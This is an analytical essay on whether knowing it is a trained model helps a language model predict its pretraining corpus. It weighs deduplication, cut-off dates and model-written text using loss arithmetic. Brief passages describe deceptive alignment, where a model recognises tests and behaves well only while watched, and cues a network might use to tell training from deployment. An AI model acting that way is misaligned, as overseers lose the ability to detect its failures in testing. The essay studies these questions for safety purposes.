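# Does knowing that it is a trained model help a language model predict text?

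## The question, and what a fact can be worth to a predictor

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use networks of this type, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a large fixed body of text, the corpus, most of which comes from the web. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant through training on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the network's own outputs are scored. A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

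The training corpus includes research papers, code, news stories and forum arguments about language models, so a base model can complete sentences about how people make language models, much as it can complete sentences about whales. A separate question is whether anything in the network connects this material with the network itself, and whether pretraining encourages that connection. If knowing "I am a network in training on this text", in some usable form, would help the network predict its corpus, pretraining should tend to build that knowledge and keep it. Otherwise, the knowledge either arises as a by-product of learning about AI or has to come from post-training.

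### Prediction loss

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the context "So long and thanks for", the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network's loss on the next token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the corpus. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit that natural logarithms produce). If it is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. The loss is zero when the network gave the correct token a probability of 1, and large when it gave that token a probability near 0. The prediction loss is the average loss over all the tokens.

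Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a context into probabilities. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and training moves the weight a little that way. A gradient signal is a change that training pushes towards because it would lower the loss. In the example, training pushes towards changes that raise the score of "all" relative to the other three words. One small step might raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.46, which lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.78. Training repeats this on other text, over billions or trillions of tokens.

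*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports the loss of Pythia-160M, a small open model whose makers published copies from many points in its training, on a fixed sample of its training corpus. The loss fell from 3.734 after 1,000 training steps to 2.677 after 10,000, which means the typical probability for the correct token rose from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 15. Most of what a network learns early on lowers its loss by large fractions of a nat, while the candidates for self-knowledge lower it by far less.

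Pretraining scores the network only on how well it predicts text, not on whether its statements about itself are true. The corpus contains many first-person sentences, such as "I was born in Ohio", that are false of the network. Training therefore reinforces self-knowledge only if it helps the network assign higher probability to tokens that were mostly written by people about other things.

### The amnesiac and the newspaper

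The usual term for the knowledge at issue is situational awareness. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, gave it a definition in three parts. A model is situationally aware if

1. it knows the full development process of models like itself (training, testing, deployment) in technical detail, about as well as a human engineer does;
2. it can recognise which stage of that process it is currently in, so far as the stages differ at all;
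3. its knowledge on both counts is self-locating.

They explain the last condition with a story. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia so extreme that he has no idea who he is. He learns various facts about the actor Brad Pitt from a newspaper article. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness, he will do nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt. Self-locating knowledge is knowing that a description applies to oneself, as opposed to knowing the description.

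Philosophers have discussed similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) begins with John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack before realising that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but no description of that person, however complete, would have made him check his own cart unless he realised that it described him. In another of Perry's examples, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning who or where he is, like someone with an excellent map that has no "you are here" arrow.

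In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues define what it means for a network to "know" something by how it behaves. A model knows a proposition if it answers yes however it is asked whether the proposition is true. Its knowledge is self-locating if, whenever that knowledge implies that a certain output is the best one for it to give, it gives that output. They state this in terms of a reward but allow that a loss function would also work. For a base model, the best output is a set of probabilities, so the counterpart of taking the medicine is a shift in those probabilities. This happens when the network has learned from some document that texts in corpus D have a certain peculiarity, and it predicts accordingly on a text from D that never mentions D.

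The full definition demands much more than this question needs. A network might benefit from knowing one modest fact about its corpus without an engineer's understanding of the rest, so the condition that matters here is self-location. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, so a network that has learned the peculiarity from many examples, without anything resembling the thought "this is my corpus", scores just as well. This simpler explanation is available for every proposed use of self-knowledge.

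The answer matters for safety testing. Developers test models before release, and a model with bad aims that recognised a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, without anyone noticing that the test had failed. The literature calls this deceptive alignment. Several arguments about deceptive models take this form, and they require a model that knows it is in training or under test. Such knowledge is far from sufficient. As Berglund and colleagues note, the dangerous cases also involve misaligned goals and an ability to make long-term plans, and neither follows from being good at predicting text.

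It also matters when the knowledge arises. They suggest that awareness from later training on dialogue may be easier for people to control than awareness that emerged in pretraining. One possible reason is that if self-knowledge lowers the loss, a developer who wants a model without it is working against the gradient throughout pretraining. If it is a by-product, removing some documents from the corpus might remove it without making the model's predictions much worse.

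### Two parts of the loss

How much could any fact be worth to a predictor? Write X for the next token, C for the context, p for the true distribution of the next token given the context, and q for the network's. The expected loss is the average of −log q(X|C). Adding and subtracting log p(X|C) splits it in two:

expected loss = H(X|C) + E[KL(p||q)]

The first term is the average entropy of p. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is over the possible next tokens, so this term measures how uncertain the next token remains given the context. (When people speak of a model's entropy, they usually mean the entropy of its prediction q.) The second term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss a network incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*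 (2025) gives the proof and its main consequence, which is that training to minimise the loss minimises only the divergence, because the entropy term H(X|C) does not depend on the network's weights.

Suppose the true frequencies of the four words after "So long and thanks for" in the corpus are 50% for "all", 30% for "the", 15% for "your" and 5% for "that". The network's expected loss is then 1.154 nats, of which 1.142 are entropy and 0.012 are divergence. It has almost nothing left to learn here, although its loss is still well above zero. This split is harder to determine outside invented cases. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which calls the divergence excess entropy, points out that one cannot tell from the loss on a given word how much of it is excess without asking humans.

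That paper takes p to be the distribution of human writing. For the present question, p has to be the distribution of the pretraining corpus, because a network's loss is an average over the text that remained after the compilers chose their sources, set cut-off dates and discarded material.

Let S be some further fact. The best possible predictor has a loss of H(X|C) without S and H(X|C,S) with it. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(X;S|C), the amount that S reveals about the next token beyond what the context already reveals. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, show that when there are at least three possible outcomes, every loss function that meets one mild condition on data processing measures the benefit of side information by this same quantity, up to a constant factor.

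I(X;S|C) is a ceiling because it compares two ideal predictors. A real network may lack S or use it poorly. Its predictions also start out diverging from the true distribution, and S may help remove this divergence even where the ceiling is zero. How much S can help a predictor depends on whether S varies across the corpus and whether the context already determines it.

### Constant facts, missing facts and facts in plain view

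"I am in training on this corpus" is true at every token of the corpus, so it cannot help distinguish one case from another. Formally, I(X;S|C) can be no larger than H(S|C), the uncertainty about S that remains given the context, and for a constant this is zero. Once q fits p, then, knowing this fact cannot improve its predictions. Knowing where a corpus came from does tell one something about what is in it, but those regularities are part of p, and a network that has fitted p has already learned them, whether or not it represents where they came from.

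A constant fact can still speed up learning before q fits p. Imagine a corpus whose compilers replaced every telephone number with a fixed placeholder and described the change in a paper. A network that could apply the paper to its own input would predict the placeholder from the start, while one that could not would assign too much probability to digits for the first few dozen or few hundred numbers. After that, the two would predict alike. In a discussion they mark as speculative, Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model may get no benefit from understanding documents about its corpus if ordinary learning from examples always happens first.

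They also construct a case where a network never learns to make the right predictions from examples alone. Suppose many texts in the corpus come with their hash (a scrambled digest that a fixed program computes from the text), and the program's code is in the corpus as well. No number of examples will teach a network to predict the digests, so it would have to recall the code and apply it. A fact that "only speeds up learning" can therefore be a large benefit if the network would otherwise never learn. But it is doubtful how much this case supports the value of self-knowledge, because a network that had learned to compute the function could apply it wherever a digest follows a text, without representing whose training data the text was. It is also unclear whether any network could carry out such a computation within a single prediction.

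Other facts vary from passage to passage and are missing from the context, such as whether the network has already trained on this passage. The passage looks the same either way, so an ideal predictor that sees only the context can gain up to I(X;S|C) from being told. *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* relies on a fact of this type in its scenario about deduplication, the removal of repeated passages from a corpus. Self-knowledge of this kind could in principle lower the minimum achievable loss, which fitting q more closely to p(X|C) cannot do. But because the fact is not in the context, it can affect the prediction only through the weights. The weights must therefore hold some trace of what the network has trained on, and the network must be able to retrieve it at the right moment.

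The bound by H(S|C) means that a yes-or-no fact is worth at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, at a single token. If the fact is true of only one context in a thousand and the context gives no hint of it, the average ceiling drops to 0.008 nats per token. If the fact concerns a whole passage, it can reduce the total loss over that passage by at most 0.69 nats, however long the passage is, because the reductions on successive tokens can't add up to more than the information in the fact. After a few telling tokens, the text has revealed whatever the fact would have revealed. These limits assume that the predictor without the fact is ideal. An imperfect predictor could gain more, since the fact might also correct errors that the predictor could have avoided without it.

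Facts that the context settles are a third case. Suppose a language model wrote a passage, and a careful enough reader could tell from the style. Then S is a function of C, so I(X;S|C) is zero and an ideal predictor would gain nothing from being told S. But a real network has a limited number of weights and a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can predict much better when the relevant feature of the context is explicit than when it has to be inferred.

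Standard information theory does not account for this difference, but some more recent theory does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute, and shows that computation can create information in this sense, though not in Claude Shannon's. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further. A short key fully determines the output of a good pseudorandom generator, but the output looks like pure noise to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the key. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells evolves by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited resources would just run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn about the gliders and other shapes that emerge, even though these are not part of the rules.

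By analogy, a network could reach a better q by first working out that a language model wrote the text, even though the context implies it. The essay *implications of predicting the next token* makes this kind of argument about model-written text. The theory shows that such shortcuts are possible, but not that this one exists or that a network would find it before another that works equally well.

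The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. A context may make it 90% likely that a model wrote the passage without settling the question. A predictor can work out the 90% by improving q. The remaining uncertainty, at most 0.33 nats, is due to a missing fact, which a network cannot recover with more computation if its weights contain nothing relevant.

### Frequency times saving

The prediction loss is an average over all tokens in the corpus, so a piece of knowledge lowers it by the fraction of tokens where the knowledge matters times the average reduction in loss on those tokens. Most tokens of most documents have nothing to do with how the corpus came about or who wrote the text.

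Michaud, Liu and colleagues built a theory of training on this sum in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge, each of which it either has or lacks. Piece k affects a fraction p_k of the predictions and lowers the loss on those from b to a, so learning it lowers the average loss by p_k(b − a). If every piece lowers the loss by about the same amount where it applies, a network should learn the pieces in order of frequency, and the rare ones last or never. In a toy problem with 500 separate subtasks, small networks learned the subtasks roughly in that order. The evidence for real language models is more tentative. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several pieces of knowledge contribute to the same prediction. If so, how much one piece lowers the loss depends on which others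 the network already has.

Suppose a fact about the corpus raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.6, but only at one token in 20,000. Loss at those tokens falls by ln 3, or 1.10 nats, which is large, but average loss falls by only 1.10/20,000, or about 0.000055 nats. Pythia-160M's average loss fell about 19,000 times as much between training steps 1,000 and 10,000.

The same figure looks large when summed over a corpus of ten trillion tokens. The savings come to 550 million nats, or about 100 megabytes of compression, while a sentence or two describing the fact would take up perhaps 200 bytes. A method that chose what to store by weighing storage against total savings would include the fact. Gradient descent instead updates the weights from one batch of text at a time. In a batch of four million tokens, about 200 would bear on the fact, and each of those would also affect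 the weights for many other reasons.

Mistakes reduce the saving. If the network in the example applies its fact a little too freely, it might wrongly lower the correct token's probability from 0.50 to 0.45 at one token in 2,000. Each mistake adds only 0.105 nats of loss, but mistakes are ten times as common as successes, so together they cancel 96% of the gain. The saving must also be measured against what the network would have predicted without the fact. If ordinary learning from examples has already raised the correct token's probability from 0.2 to 0.55, the fact can only raise it from 0.55 to 0.6, which makes it less than a twelfth as valuable. This second deduction is probably the more serious one for proposals about self-knowledge, because when a situation comes up more often, the fact is useful more often but the network also has more examples to learn from.

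A network may fail to learn a fact even when the fact would improve its predictions. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and trained networks of various sizes on the mixture. A network of 410 million weights could recall almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about four fifths of them at 40%. Longer training did little when the share was low. At 20%, a network of 70 million weights still had near-zero accuracy after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Their explanation is that a network with limited capacity learns whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. It therefore leaves out almost all of a body of facts that lowers the loss too little per unit, even though every fact in it would have helped.

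How far this carries over is uncertain. These were small networks that had to memorise hundreds of thousands of unrelated people, whereas "this text belongs to such-and-such a corpus" is a single fact that takes up almost no capacity. The threshold also falls as networks grow, and today's leading models are vastly larger. Self-knowledge probably takes less capacity to store than to recognise when it applies. If the network already needs the machinery for recognising this for other purposes, using the fact requires no extra machinery. Otherwise, the frequency times the saving has to justify all the capacity that machinery takes up.

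### What exactly is in dispute

Discussions of whether language models come to know what they are tend to run together three different claims.

One view is that the knowledge lowers the loss. Berglund and colleagues call whether it does a key question, because if it does, training would tend to preserve the knowledge and keep it accessible. If this view is right, the network predicts some tokens in the corpus better because it knows it is a trained model, and removing only that knowledge would raise the loss on those tokens. The claim is specific enough to be wrong, and a supporter needs to explain which tokens they are, how often they occur, and why plain learning from examples does not reduce the loss as much.

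A different claim is that the knowledge arises in pretraining without lowering the loss. On this view, the network builds an increasingly detailed internal model of the world, including language models, the companies that make them and the hardware they run on. At some point, it becomes simpler for this model to include the fact that the network is itself a language model than to leave it out. Berglund and colleagues compare this with physics, where scientists accept that some regions of the universe are too distant to observe, because a theory limited to the observable part would be more complicated. The comparison is suggestive, but scientists openly prefer simple theories, and whether neural networks have a similar tendency here is an empirical question. If the claim is right, base models should show signs of self-knowledge that make no difference to their loss. Since no gradient would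 maintain this knowledge, it could also be patchy, or come and go during training.

The last claim is that the knowledge arises only in post-training, when developers do score a model on what it says about itself, and a model that claims to be human scores worse than one that says it is an AI. Berglund and colleagues question this claim too. When they wrote, post-training made up a very small part of total training and often included a penalty for straying far from the original predictor, so it was unclear how much new knowledge it could instil. It might instead bring out knowledge the model had already gained in pretraining. In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness, while the version of GPT-4 behind ChatGPT appeared to have much more. That contrast fits the claim about post-training, but GPT-4 was also a larger and later model, with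 more text about language models to learn from. All three claims are compatible with a chatbot saying it is a language model, so telling them apart requires looking at base models and at where their loss falls.

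## The view that knowing how the corpus was made helps prediction

Anyone who holds that self-knowledge lowers a model's loss has to identify which tokens it helps predict. The most specific proposals date from 2023. In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues list three ways a network could benefit from reading about its own corpus. For one of them, they cite Jacob Pfau, whose short story about deduplication follows a single network through the steps.

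A corpus is not a fair sample of the world's writing, because people assemble it by rules, which they sometimes publish. Berglund and colleagues imagine a network being trained on "The Pile v5.1", a corpus that includes the paper on the nearly identical v5.0 and the code that collected and filtered the data. A human researcher who had to guess the next token of this corpus would do better after reading the paper and the code. A network that knew it was a language model, and knew which corpus it was being trained on, could use them in the same way.

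### Omissions and cut-off dates

The paper and the code would state what the compilers left out, such as the writing of people who had opted out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the compilers discarded every Wikipedia article of 25 words or fewer, so a network that knew this could predict that no Wikipedia article in the corpus ends within its first 25 words. If the network had given "end of document" a probability of 0.1 after twenty words that read like a complete entry, ruling it out would reduce its loss on the next token by −ln 0.9, or about 0.1 nats.

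Most omissions are harder to use for prediction. Suppose a columnist who writes a fifth of a newspaper's articles has opted out. A network that gave the columnist's name a one-fifth probability in each of the paper's bylines would reduce its loss by 0.22 nats per byline if it lowered that probability to zero. But it would have had to learn the one-fifth figure from something other than the paper's articles, because the ones it trains on never carry the name.

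The second example in the appendix concerns dates. A corpus might draw on 200 sources, each covering a different time interval, and these intervals are hard to learn from the text alone because many documents are undated. Real corpora do combine sources with different end dates. The Wikipedia articles in *Olmo 3* stop in March 2023, its arXiv papers in April 2023, its mathematical web pages in September 2024 and its general web crawl in December 2024. The model could therefore train on web pages that report the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election and on Wikipedia articles written before the election.

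If a network gave a probability of 0.3 to an entry for 2024 in a Wikipedia list of past elections, knowing the cut-off would save it 0.36 nats. But Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the training tokens. If the cut-off mattered this much at one in a thousand of those tokens, the average loss would fall by about 0.00000015 nats. The network also trains on about four million documents from these sites, none of which mentions anything that happened after March 2023, so it can learn much the same thing from them.

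### A match that has to break off

Omissions and cut-off dates are fixed facts about a corpus, and a predictor that fits the corpus closely already accounts for them. Knowing the deduplication rule might improve prediction in a way that a close fit cannot. Suppose the compilers remove any passage that matches an earlier one for 2,000 tokens, and two legal notices in the corpus match through token 1,999. The compilers would have removed one of the notices if they had also matched at token 2,000, so the two must differ there.

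A network that has memorized the first notice would normally predict that the second continues the same way, but that is the one continuation the rule lets it exclude.

In Pfau's story, the network sees each passage once, can retrieve much of what it has seen, and can follow instructions. Its corpus contains several descriptions of the deduplication procedure. When the network reaches the end of the shared stretch, it retrieves the token that came next last time, along with one of these descriptions. It treats the description as an instruction and moves probability away from the remembered token. The description may come up because both passages discuss deduplication, and Pfau suggests that the habit could then grow gradually to cover passages on any subject. None of this requires elaborate planning by the network. Where two matching passages make different claims at token K, training has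 the unwelcome effect of rewarding the network for predicting something other than what it remembers.

For example, suppose the network gives the remembered token a probability of 0.9 and the true token 0.05, with the last 0.05 shared among all other tokens. If the network excludes the remembered token, it scales the remaining 0.1 up to 1, and the true token's probability rises to 0.5. The loss falls from 3.00 nats to 0.69, a drop of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

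In general, if the remembered token had probability m, excluding it reduces the loss by −ln(1 − m), which is 0.69 nats when m is 0.5 and 0.11 when m is 0.1. The rule therefore helps much only where the network assigns a high probability to the old continuation. The reduction of 2.3 nats exceeds the ceiling of ln 2 only because 0.9 was a poor prediction, which exposure to such passages would have partly corrected.

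A match improves the prediction of only one token, at its last step, however long the match is. Suppose 1% of the corpus consists of passages that repeat an earlier one for exactly K − 1 tokens. With K at 2,000, about one token in 200,000 benefits, and the average loss falls by 2.3/200,000, or 0.0000115 nats. With K at 50, one token in 4,900 benefits, and the average loss falls by 0.00047 nats.

These savings are small next to what developers gain by other means. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of loss against training compute for small networks. On that curve, a network of 344 million weights would get the same two improvements from roughly 0.006% and 0.3% more compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's large open-weight model, disregards any change to the training recipe worth less than 5%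 of compute, because chance differences between runs can be that large. Gradient descent has no such threshold, but an experimenter who wanted to detect the effect would have to look at the affected tokens, since the average loss would not reveal it.

Even the 1% is probably too high. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) predicted held-out text by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in a 360-billion-token corpus and looking up what followed it there. The median run was six tokens long.

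They also found that when the run was at least 15 tokens long, the lookup agreed with the real next token more than 75% of the time. So a long match is usually a good reason to expect the same continuation. To use Pfau's rule, a network has to copy confidently up to token 1,999 and then predict that the match will break at token 2,000.

If the model cannot count that exactly, it might instead hedge near the limit by lowering the remembered token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5. Where the match ends, this raises the true token's probability from 0.05 to 0.25 and lowers the loss by 1.61 nats, but where the match continues, it raises the loss by 0.59 nats. Hedging therefore increases the total loss if the match continues three times for every time it ends.

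### When passages come round again

Pfau acknowledges that the effect depends on how training draws its documents. If it drew each one independently from the same pool, earlier draws would not rule out any document, and some would come up more than once. If there were as many draws as documents, about 37% of the draws would be repeats, and on a repeat the remembered token is correct. The omission and cut-off examples still hold under independent sampling, because they depend on what is in the pool, not the order in which it arrives.

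Developers usually shuffle a fixed corpus and work through it, so an earlier passage can make a later one less likely, as long as the developers repeat nothing. Pfau therefore assumes a single pass, but doubts that real training would ever meet all of the story's assumptions exactly.

Recent training runs repeat much of their data. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, developers have used up the high-quality public text and now have to train on it more than once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* records that Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion unique ones. At least 42% of the training tokens were therefore repeats. Training passed over the code 2.3 times on average. After 1,999 matching tokens, a text that is about to diverge from an earlier document looks just like a second copy of it, and a second copy is far more likely.

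People who compile training corpora seldom apply a strict K-token rule. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) came closest in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. When two documents shared a stretch of at least 50 tokens, they cut it from one of them. In the web corpus C4, 7.18% of tokens lay in such stretches. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that searches a whole corpus at once, which is the closest recent practice comes to Pfau's assumption.

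Others split the corpus into shards and search each separately. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that which copies survive then depends on which ones happened to land in the same shard. *Olmo 3* used 57 shards, kept at least one copy of each repeated stretch, and set its threshold at 500 bytes, which doesn't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. It then repeated the best web pages up to seven times. Reflection compared whole documents by overall similarity, which sets no maximum length for a repeated passage.

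Near-duplicates do survive all this, but a network can learn where many of them will differ without using the rule. Lee and colleagues found that many are computer-generated pages in which only names, places or dates change. Two of their examples are flight advertisements that differ in the cities and the months. The match between such pages ends wherever the template has a slot, and a network can learn to expect a new city there without knowing K.

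### Does heavier curation raise the value?

Pfau has argued that the gain from situational awareness should grow as developers clean their corpora more strictly, as they have for years. This is plausible, because every filter widens the gap between the corpus and ordinary writing, so a predictor that expected ordinary writing would have more to correct. The gap is now very wide. *Olmo 3* describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents and having 9.7 billion left after filtering and deduplication, before the final mix was chosen.

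However, a base model has never trained on the discarded documents, so its expectations already reflect most of the correction for filtering. Much recent filtering is also hard to summarize. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection had a language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on the labels. A reader would still have to run the classifier to find out which pages were kept. Knowing that a classifier selected the pages therefore helps prediction very little compared with knowing a definite rule, such as "no Wikipedia articles under 26 words".

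One recent form of heavier curation does produce a sharp regularity, much like Pfau's. To keep test questions out of the corpus, Reflection discarded any document containing at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-token sequences. If a page in the corpus has quoted the first quarter of a known test question, the quotation must therefore end soon, however often the developers repeat the corpus. But the network can use this regularity only if it would otherwise have predicted the rest of the question, and the same filter has removed the pages that quote the question in full.

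Synthetic rewriting points the same way as repetition. For a late stage of training, the *Olmo 3* team had one language model rewrite mathematical web pages and another turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Rewriting repeats content in new words, so it creates further duplicates that no exact match can find. A network that had read the recipe would know about the seven formats in advance, but with 101 million of these question documents in the mix, it would hardly need to. (Whether text written by models rewards knowledge of how models write is a different matter.)

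The appendix also assumes that a paper on one version of a corpus describes the next. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked this kind of documentation for 41 model releases from 17 families. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, there were 9 cases where the later release met a data-processing criterion that the earlier one had missed, and 13 where it missed one that the earlier one had met. All 14 fully open releases described their processing techniques well enough to get credit, but only 6 of the 27 releases with open weights and limited access to data and code did.

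A missed criterion does not mean that the procedure changed, so an old paper may still describe a new corpus correctly, but a network would have no good way to tell whether it does. The *Olmo 3* report presents its method for removing repeated stretches of text as new, so the model is unlikely to have trained on a description of it. Overall, the practices of 2025 and 2026 greatly weaken the deduplication example. The other two examples still hold, but they are facts that a network can easily learn from the text.

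### Examples against descriptions

The intuition about the human researcher depends on the researcher having seen little of the corpus, but a network is trained on trillions of tokens of it. On the assumptions above for K = 2,000, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain 50 million near misses, each of which would push the weights towards predicting the break. If there were only a hundred near misses, the network might well need the description, but then the rule would reduce the total loss over the entire run by only 230 nats.

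For deduplication, the description would save the network little work. To use the rule, the network needs a mechanism that compares the current text with passages stored in its weights and counts how long they have matched. The paper gives the number 2,000 but not this mechanism, and the network could not use the number without it. A network that already had the mechanism could learn the number from a modest set of examples.

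Berglund and colleagues expect only "slightly better predictions" from reading the paper and the code. The gain would be far larger in their hash case, which answers the worry that learning from examples always comes first. A digest from SHA-256, a common hash function, contains 256 unpredictable bits, so computing it would reduce the loss by 177 nats.

But SHA-256 processes each block of text in 64 rounds, and each round depends on the result of the one before. A network runs through its layers in sequence for each token, and Reflection's network has 52 layers, so it is hard to see how it could process even one block while making a single prediction. Developers don't expect networks to learn hashes either. Reflection filters "hash dumps" out of its code as part of removing "unlearnable data".

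Supporting the view requires a more ordinary case, in which a rule is hard to infer from examples but easy to apply once stated. A list of people who opted out of the corpus might qualify. Suppose that 10,000 names are missing and that a network, based on what it has learned elsewhere, gives them an average combined probability of 1 in 100,000 per token. Each name is so rare that the network would take a very long time to learn from the text that it is missing, whereas the list identifies all of them at once. Ruling them out would reduce the loss by about 0.00001 nats per token, about as much as the deduplication rule with K at 2,000. This may be the best case for the view, though the network would have to recall a long list whenever one of the names becomes likely.

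### Whether the rule needs an "I"

Suppose a network learned from a paper that texts in corpus D obey some rule R, and predicted accordingly. It would have inferred "texts here obey R" from "texts in D obey R", which Berglund and colleagues would count as self-locating knowledge. But this knowledge is about which corpus the text comes from, not about who is reading it. A human proofreader working through D could use "texts here obey R" just as well, without being a language model or believing that anyone was training one.

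The network may not even need the "here" during pretraining. Every token that counts towards the loss comes from D, so the network never has to distinguish D from anything else and can treat R as true of all text. Cut-off dates are an exception because they differ between sources, but there the network has to recognise the source, such as Wikipedia, rather than D.

Deduplication comes closest to requiring a network to represent itself, because the rule concerns passages that this particular network has already seen in training. But the network could apply the rule using a signal that grows stronger as familiar text continues, provided that the signal measured the length of the match and lowered the probability of the remembered token at the right point. Such a circuit would not have to represent whose memory it is. Experiments are needed to find out what networks actually store about their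 training. Pfau proposed training a network on a toy corpus that both obeys a deduplication rule and explains it, to see how easily the network learns to use the explanation.

Pfau also suggests that a network could use duplicates to tell training from deployment. If training never contains a match of K or more tokens, a network that sees one could infer that it is not in training. Recognising its stage of development in this way would be part of situational awareness proper. However, this inference would not lower the pretraining loss, because under a strict rule such matches never occur in pretraining, and if developers repeat the corpus, they occur all the time and no longer distinguish the two stages.

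## The view that predicting model-written text rewards a model of oneself

Knowing how people assembled a corpus helps a model predict very few tokens. Text by other language models is far more common, so self-knowledge is more likely to help a model predict it. Berglund and colleagues raised this possibility in an appendix in 2023, and the 2026 essay on what predicting the next token implies makes the full argument.

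The essay argues that to predict the exact next word, a network has to infer what kind of process is producing the text. Usually that process is a person's mind, but text crawled from the web also includes the output of Python interpreters, Unix shells and language models. When a language model wrote the passage, the network has to predict what a system much like itself would write next. The essay assumes that such systems come to represent problems in similar ways. If so, the network does not have to model an unfamiliar human author from scratch, because its own response to the passage is a fair guess at the other model's.

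A model of itself helps the network predict only model-written text, so training should also teach the network to detect signs of model authorship. The incentive should grow with the share of model-written text in the corpus, and no filter removes all such text.

The essay concedes two limits. First, a network never sees its own output in pretraining. The model-written text in its corpus comes from earlier, related models, so any self-model it forms describes them. Second, the network builds this self-model with the same mechanisms it uses to model every other author, and a misleading line in the context can distort it just as easily. These concessions weaken the view considerably, because what remains could be described as a detailed picture of how language models write, which a network might have without connecting it to itself.

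### What the network would consult

A base model has no writing habits apart from its predictions. Working out what it would write after a given context means computing its next-token probabilities, which it does anyway. If another base model trained on much the same human text wrote a passage, the two models' probabilities will be close, so the first can predict the passage well without identifying its author.

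The predicting network can still gain if the author's probabilities differ from its own in some regular way. People often run models at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose both networks give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the author's text is sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The predicting network's expected loss is 0.911 nats if it uses its original probabilities and 0.854 nats if it sharpens them in the same way, a reduction of 0.057 nats.

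When a network predicts model-written text, its own predictions, suitably adjusted, are the best guide to the other author. But all it needs is a rule such as "when the text keeps taking the most likely option, become more confident", which also works for legal boilerplate.

Most of the model-written text on the web probably comes from chatbots, and the shortcut looks worse for predicting their text. Post-training changed how chatbots write, and a network still in pretraining has not gone through it. Its own probabilities are a poor guide to the habits that set chatbots apart, so it has to learn them from examples, as it learns the habits of sports reporters. A newer network may also be more capable than the model that wrote the text. If the older model got a multiplication wrong and the newer one would get it right, the newer one would predict the wrong text by relying on its own answer.

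A defender of the essay could answer that the resemblance goes deeper than the final probabilities. Two related networks might get the same date wrong for the same reason. A network that had some evidence for the true date, but also a tendency towards the wrong one, would predict better by following that tendency when the text came from a related network. For the shortcut to work in general, a network needs internal processes that predict model-written text well and human-written text badly, and it has to rely on them more when it recognises a model's text. Such processes may exist, but their benefit would be limited to what the network could not learn from examples.

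### How much of the web models have written

The web now contains a great many examples of model-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many corpora draw on. They ran detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working back at the later rate gives about 11% for January 2025, just after Olmo 3's general web crawl ended.

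These are shares of pages, and they include pages that a model only revised. If the counted pages are half as long as the others, and models wrote half of their tokens, then a 24% share of pages means that models wrote about 7% of all tokens. Visokay and colleagues put the share of pages at 27.5% for the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and at 11.6% for the most central ones. A filter that favours well-known sites would lower the overall share. But developers also deliberately add model-written text, such as Olmo 3's rewritten web pages.

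If we generously assume that the temperature adjustment reduced the loss by 0.057 nats on every model-written token, the average loss would fall by 0.004 nats if 7% of tokens were model-written, and by 0.014 nats if 24% were. Even the smaller figure is about eight times the gain from the deduplication rule with a limit of 50 tokens, and more than 300 times the gain with a limit of 2,000. Judging only by how often model-written text appears, this proposal is much more serious than any about how compilers build a corpus.

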